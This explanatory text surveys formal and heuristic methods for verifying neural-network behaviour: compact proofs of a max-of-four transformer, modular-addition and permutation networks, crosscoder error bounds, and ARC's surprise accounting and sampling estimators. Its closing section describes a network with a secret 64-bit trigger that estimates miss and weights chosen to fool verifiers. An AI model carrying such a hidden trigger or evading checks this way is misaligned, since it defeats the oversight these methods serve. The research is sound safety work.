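Once a researcher works out how a network does a task, they can write the method down as an algorithm and compare the network with the algorithm instead of with a second network. A correct algorithm should also shorten the proof, because the proof can follow the algorithm's steps and leave out whatever it shows to be irrelevant. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tested this on a transformer small enough to check on every input. Understanding the mechanism cut the computation needed for the proofs by a factor of millions, but the proofs that needed the least computation guaranteed much less.

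### The largest of four numbers

The transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starts. On average they were right on 99.92 percent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

All of them use roughly the same method. The head gives each number a weight that is multiplied by about 3.4 each time the number goes up by 1, then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. For the input 5, 12, 33, 30, the weight on 33 is about 41 times the weight on 30, so 33 gets nearly 98 percent of the attention. If the input has one 33 and three 32s, the weights are closer together and the 33 gets only about 53 percent.

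Because the networks make a few mistakes, nobody can prove them equivalent to "output the largest number". The team instead proved lower bounds on their accuracy. Running every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation, while a proof that accuracy is at least 0 percent takes no computation and is useless.

The first shortcut, the cubic proof, relies on how attention averages. If the network answers 33 on every input that contains 33, ends in 30 and has at most one other value, either 5 or 12, then it must also answer 33 on the earlier input 5, 12, 33, 30. The proof therefore only has to cover three values at a time. The computation required grows with the cube of the number of possible values, compared with the fifth power for brute force.

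Proofs that need less computation use more of the explanation. Because the head puts little attention on small numbers, a proof can group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for them. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how many parameters the explanation leaves free.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
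| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2.1 million | 70.2% | 8,200 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2.1 million | 34.9% | 8,200 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 4.2 million | 67.5% | 4,100 |
| Sub-cubic, cheapest treatment of attention | 2.1 million | 31.6% | 4,100 |

The averaging trick addresses a common source of inaccuracy in proofs that take little compute. Suppose a score has two parts that both depend on y. The parts are 10 and 0 when y = 0, and 0 and 10 when y = 1. Another variable can raise or lower the second part by up to 1, so the total is never below 9. A proof that minimises each part separately gives a lower bound of 0 + (−1) = −1, because it uses y = 1 for the first part and y = 0 for the second. False negatives at cut points arise in much the same way. The trick moves the second part's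 average for each y into the first part and bounds only what remains, which gives 10 − 1 = 9.

The reduction in computation grows with the length of the input. For a transformer that finds the largest of 20 numbers, checking by brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4 percent accuracy on average.

### Why small errors spoil a proof

Gross and colleagues also asked whether a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. Their explanation implies that a number's attention weight depends only on its size. If that were exactly true, the table of weights for every pair of numbers would have rank one, so a single list of 64 values could generate it. In the trained networks, the leading pattern in this table was about 620 times stronger than the next. Networks where this ratio was higher tended to get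 tighter bounds from proofs of the same length. For one family of proofs, the ratio accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the bound.

That is only a correlation, but the parts of the network that were hard to shorten suggest the same conclusion. The team had to multiply out the matrices for the copying step in full, apparently because they did not understand how the head copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions.

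Even a good explanation leaves small errors, and a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. Suppose 10,000 parts of a network each add an error of 0.001 with a random sign. The total is typically about 0.1, but without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for 10. Gross and colleagues had this problem with the attention table, which is a product of four matrices. Replacing the product with a rank-one version caused little error, but replacing each of the four matrices separately gave a worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why a network's errors stay small.

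### Proofs about addition and permutations

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, moved on to networks with an MLP. They chose the pizza networks from the previous section, which have to double an angle. Earlier researchers had confirmed that the MLP does this by running every input. Yip's team found that its neurons approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU( cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ) ) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

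The integral runs over a full circle. Each neuron acts as one thin rectangle under the curve, and its weights set the rectangle's position and width. A program can therefore bound the error from the weights alone, in time proportional to the number of neurons plus p, without trying all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

For the four frequencies in their main network, the proven upper bounds on relative error ranged from 48 to 70 percent, while the true errors ranged from 3 to 5 percent. These bounds cover the main nonlinear part of the MLP, not the accuracy of the whole network. They are loose because some stretches of the curve have too many rectangles and others too few. The resulting errors partly cancel, but the team knew no computationally efficient way to prove how much.

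The analysis also explained why these networks' scores fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula. Each neuron carries a weaker wave at twice its main frequency. This wave supports the correct answer when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, which is when the pizza algorithm fails.

Proofs can also help choose between explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier teams had published different explanations of such networks, and Wu and colleagues proposed a third that accounts for both teams' observations.

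The verifier first builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of the symmetry in the explanation, the ideal network gives the correct answer the same lead on every input, so one run is enough to measure that lead. The verifier then bounds the difference between the real and ideal networks' scores. Wherever the lead is larger than that difference, the real network must be right.

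The new explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time that brute force took. The team also turned one of the older explanations into a proof, but it couldn't guarantee accuracy above 0 percent for any network. The team examined networks on which its own explanation had failed and found that many worked differently from the way it described.

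Wu and colleagues warn against reading too much into a failed proof, because a researcher turning an informal explanation into a formal bound may make the bound needlessly pessimistic. The more common causal test can instead favour a false explanation. It did so when the team applied it to a network for which they knew the older explanation could not hold.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose because they assess accuracy and simplicity together. A lookup table of a network's answers is perfectly accurate, but it doesn't make the proof any shorter.

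### Checking an explanation step by step

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) sets out axioms that require the explanation to match the network at every step, which a bound on accuracy doesn't. It divides the network and the explanation into the same number of steps. One function translates the network's activations into the explanation's terms, for example from a list of numbers to "the first clause is true", and another translates back. Each of four conditions must hold on all but a fraction ε of inputs.

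| | All steps up to this one | This step alone |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the intermediate results | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence |
| Put the explanation's steps into the network and compare the final answers | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |

Component equivalence is similar to how a checker proves blocks equivalent one at a time between cut points. Component replaceability resembles Brand's 1993 test, which allows one signal to replace another if no output changes.

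Exact cut points pass on no error, but the tolerances here add up across steps, as they do over several rounds of compression. If each of 20 steps fails on a different 5 percent of inputs, every step passes at ε = 0.05, yet the whole explanation may be wrong on every input. Palumbo and colleagues therefore test the whole chain as well as each step. They point out that the best-known study of modular addition tested only the steps separately.

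They check the conditions on sample inputs. If 10,000 random inputs produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 0.03 percent with 95 percent confidence. Sampling also avoids false negatives, since it only uses internal states that the network reaches. But it can miss a failure that a solver would find.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a network that does modular addition and to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable. Each formula had ten clauses of two variables or their negations, with at most five variables in all. The transformer's first part identifies the clauses, and its second part tries different assignments of true and false. They report evidence that both explanations meet the four conditions.

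### From toy networks to language models

Gross's proofs had to be written by hand for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them automatically. A crosscoder is a small network trained to describe a larger model's activations at many layers with one list of features. The proof passes an error bound through the layers:

error at this layer ≤ K × error at the previous layer + new error at this layer

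K is the most the layer can magnify a difference. On a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the researchers obtained useful bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model. They traced much of the new error to features that affect the same neuron. Penalising such overlaps during training raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 60 percent and barely reduced the description's accuracy.

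*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* reports how closely an interpretable replacement matches each layer of GPT-2 when someone swaps words for synonyms. The guaranteed match gets worse in later layers. A direct search for bad inputs also found larger mismatches there, so weakness in the verifier doesn't fully explain the decline. Training one replacement with verification in mind reduced the bound on its error by about 90 percent, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features were certain to survive a change of wording.

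The researchers could not track the set of possible inputs through the whole model, so they estimated a separate set at each layer. Nobody has yet combined the results into one proof.

Two other projects seek guarantees for narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies statements about a model's attention for a neighbourhood of inputs instead of a single one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a network verifier to find the parts of a model that reproduce its behaviour throughout a region. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), this method and compact proofs still work only on small models.

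### Estimating instead of proving

ARC funded Gross's work but thinks that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A proof has to account for every way the parts could interact, including ways irrelevant to the behaviour in question. It often has to show that no hidden pattern exists, which can be extremely hard. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be 0, but nobody has proved it.

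ARC proposes heuristic explanations instead, which give a best guess by assuming that there is no pattern unless someone has pointed one out. The guess can change when someone finds more structure. ARC's heuristic explanation of the largest-number network follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst. Its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are.

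To compare explanations, ARC uses what it calls surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Both terms are in bits, and a lower total means a better explanation. ARC's example is an eight-input circuit whose two halves feed a final OR gate. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

| What the explanation points out | Cost of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
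|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Each AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

Without an explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, so encoding 256 of them takes 256 bits. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, which reduces each TRUE to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. Describing the NOT gates takes another 15 bits and raises the probability of TRUE to 78 percent, which saves barely more than the 15 bits added. With seven more bits for the AND and OR gates, the explanation shows that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other, so one of them must be TRUE.

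This last explanation is a proof that an equivalence checker would find immediately. In an and-inverter graph, x AND y and (NOT x) OR (NOT y) use the same node with opposite signs, so structural hashing would merge the two halves without calling a solver. ARC intends its method for cases with no such proof, such as a cryptographic function whose outputs look random.

### Competing with random sampling

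ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) measures an estimate's success against random sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that an estimator with a good explanation can do at least as well by reasoning from the network's structure.

Let θ be the network's weights, M its output, and π an explanation no longer than a constant multiple of θ. The network has two inputs, a context c and a random input x. For any tolerance ε, the estimator G may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network. Its average squared error must satisfy

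E over c of [ ( G(θ, π, c, ε) − average over x of M(c, x) )² ] ≤ ε² × E over c of [ variance over x of M(c, x) ]

The right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling with 1/ε² runs. ARC added the context because π could otherwise just contain the answer. A short explanation can't contain the answers for every context.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs checked. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would correct the average for only those 100 inputs, giving 100/2ⁿ, where n is the number of input bits, because the explanation gives no reason to expect an output of 1 on the others.

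Using structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so that the disaster has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling it directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proved a version of this for networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The paper's program calculates how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer, without ever running the network on an input. For example, if a neuron's sum is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average after the ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The program also tracks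 cumulants, which include means, covariances and higher-order relations among several neurons.

For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the new method takes n/ε². The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions and a small enough error tolerance, but the team also tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256.

| Hidden layers | Advantage over sampling for the same number of operations |
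|---|---|
| 2 | around 1,000 times |
| 4 | 10 to 100 times |
| 8 | worse than sampling at the highest order tested |

These figures count operations. In actual running time the method is often slower than sampling, because the team has not optimised the code.

The method did best on rare events, where sampling fails. Using about as much computation as 5,695 runs, it estimated probabilities near one in 600,000 with a relative error below 30 percent. Sampling with that many runs would usually produce no such event.

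The result is encouraging because it deals with random interactions, the kind of noise that spoiled Gross's proofs. But a network with random weights has learned nothing, so there is no algorithm to explain. Training can make particular higher-order relations important, which the current method would ignore. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* treats the random network as the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which is still missing, would update the explanation each time training changes the weights, and ARC expects it to be much harder.

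### Rare inputs and deliberate attacks

An estimate guarantees nothing about any particular input. Suppose a network misbehaves only when its input contains a secret 64-bit key. A random input triggers the misbehavior about once in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ tries, so an estimate that ignores it is almost perfectly accurate, but an attacker who knows the key can trigger it every time. Gross's proofs also leave some inputs unverified, but they guarantee the right answer on the rest.

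When a reader asked ARC how surprise accounting could rule out behaviour that nobody has observed, ARC replied that an explanation of common behaviour may also cover the rare cases. In the Boolean example, sampling might show only that the circuit outputs TRUE at least 99 percent of the time. The best explanation would probably still be the 23-bit one, which shows that the circuit always outputs TRUE.

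ARC also hopes to use its estimates during training. Developers would search for the kinds of input most likely to cause a disaster, estimate the probability of disaster on those inputs, and train the model to reduce that probability. This would help with rare failures if the search included the inputs that cause them.

Deliberate attacks are harder to address. The matching sampling principle covers only average accuracy over contexts, and ARC excludes questions chosen to fool the estimator. The estimator also doesn't have to verify its explanation, whereas an equivalence checker has to prove its guesses. ARC considers an unverified explanation acceptable if a program builds it by tracking the network's training, since the program would then detect any unusual selection of weights.

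Wu and colleagues list networks with adversarially chosen weights as an open problem and expect a solution to require a record of how the adversary chose the weights. A developer can keep that record for its own model, but an attacker has no reason to provide one.
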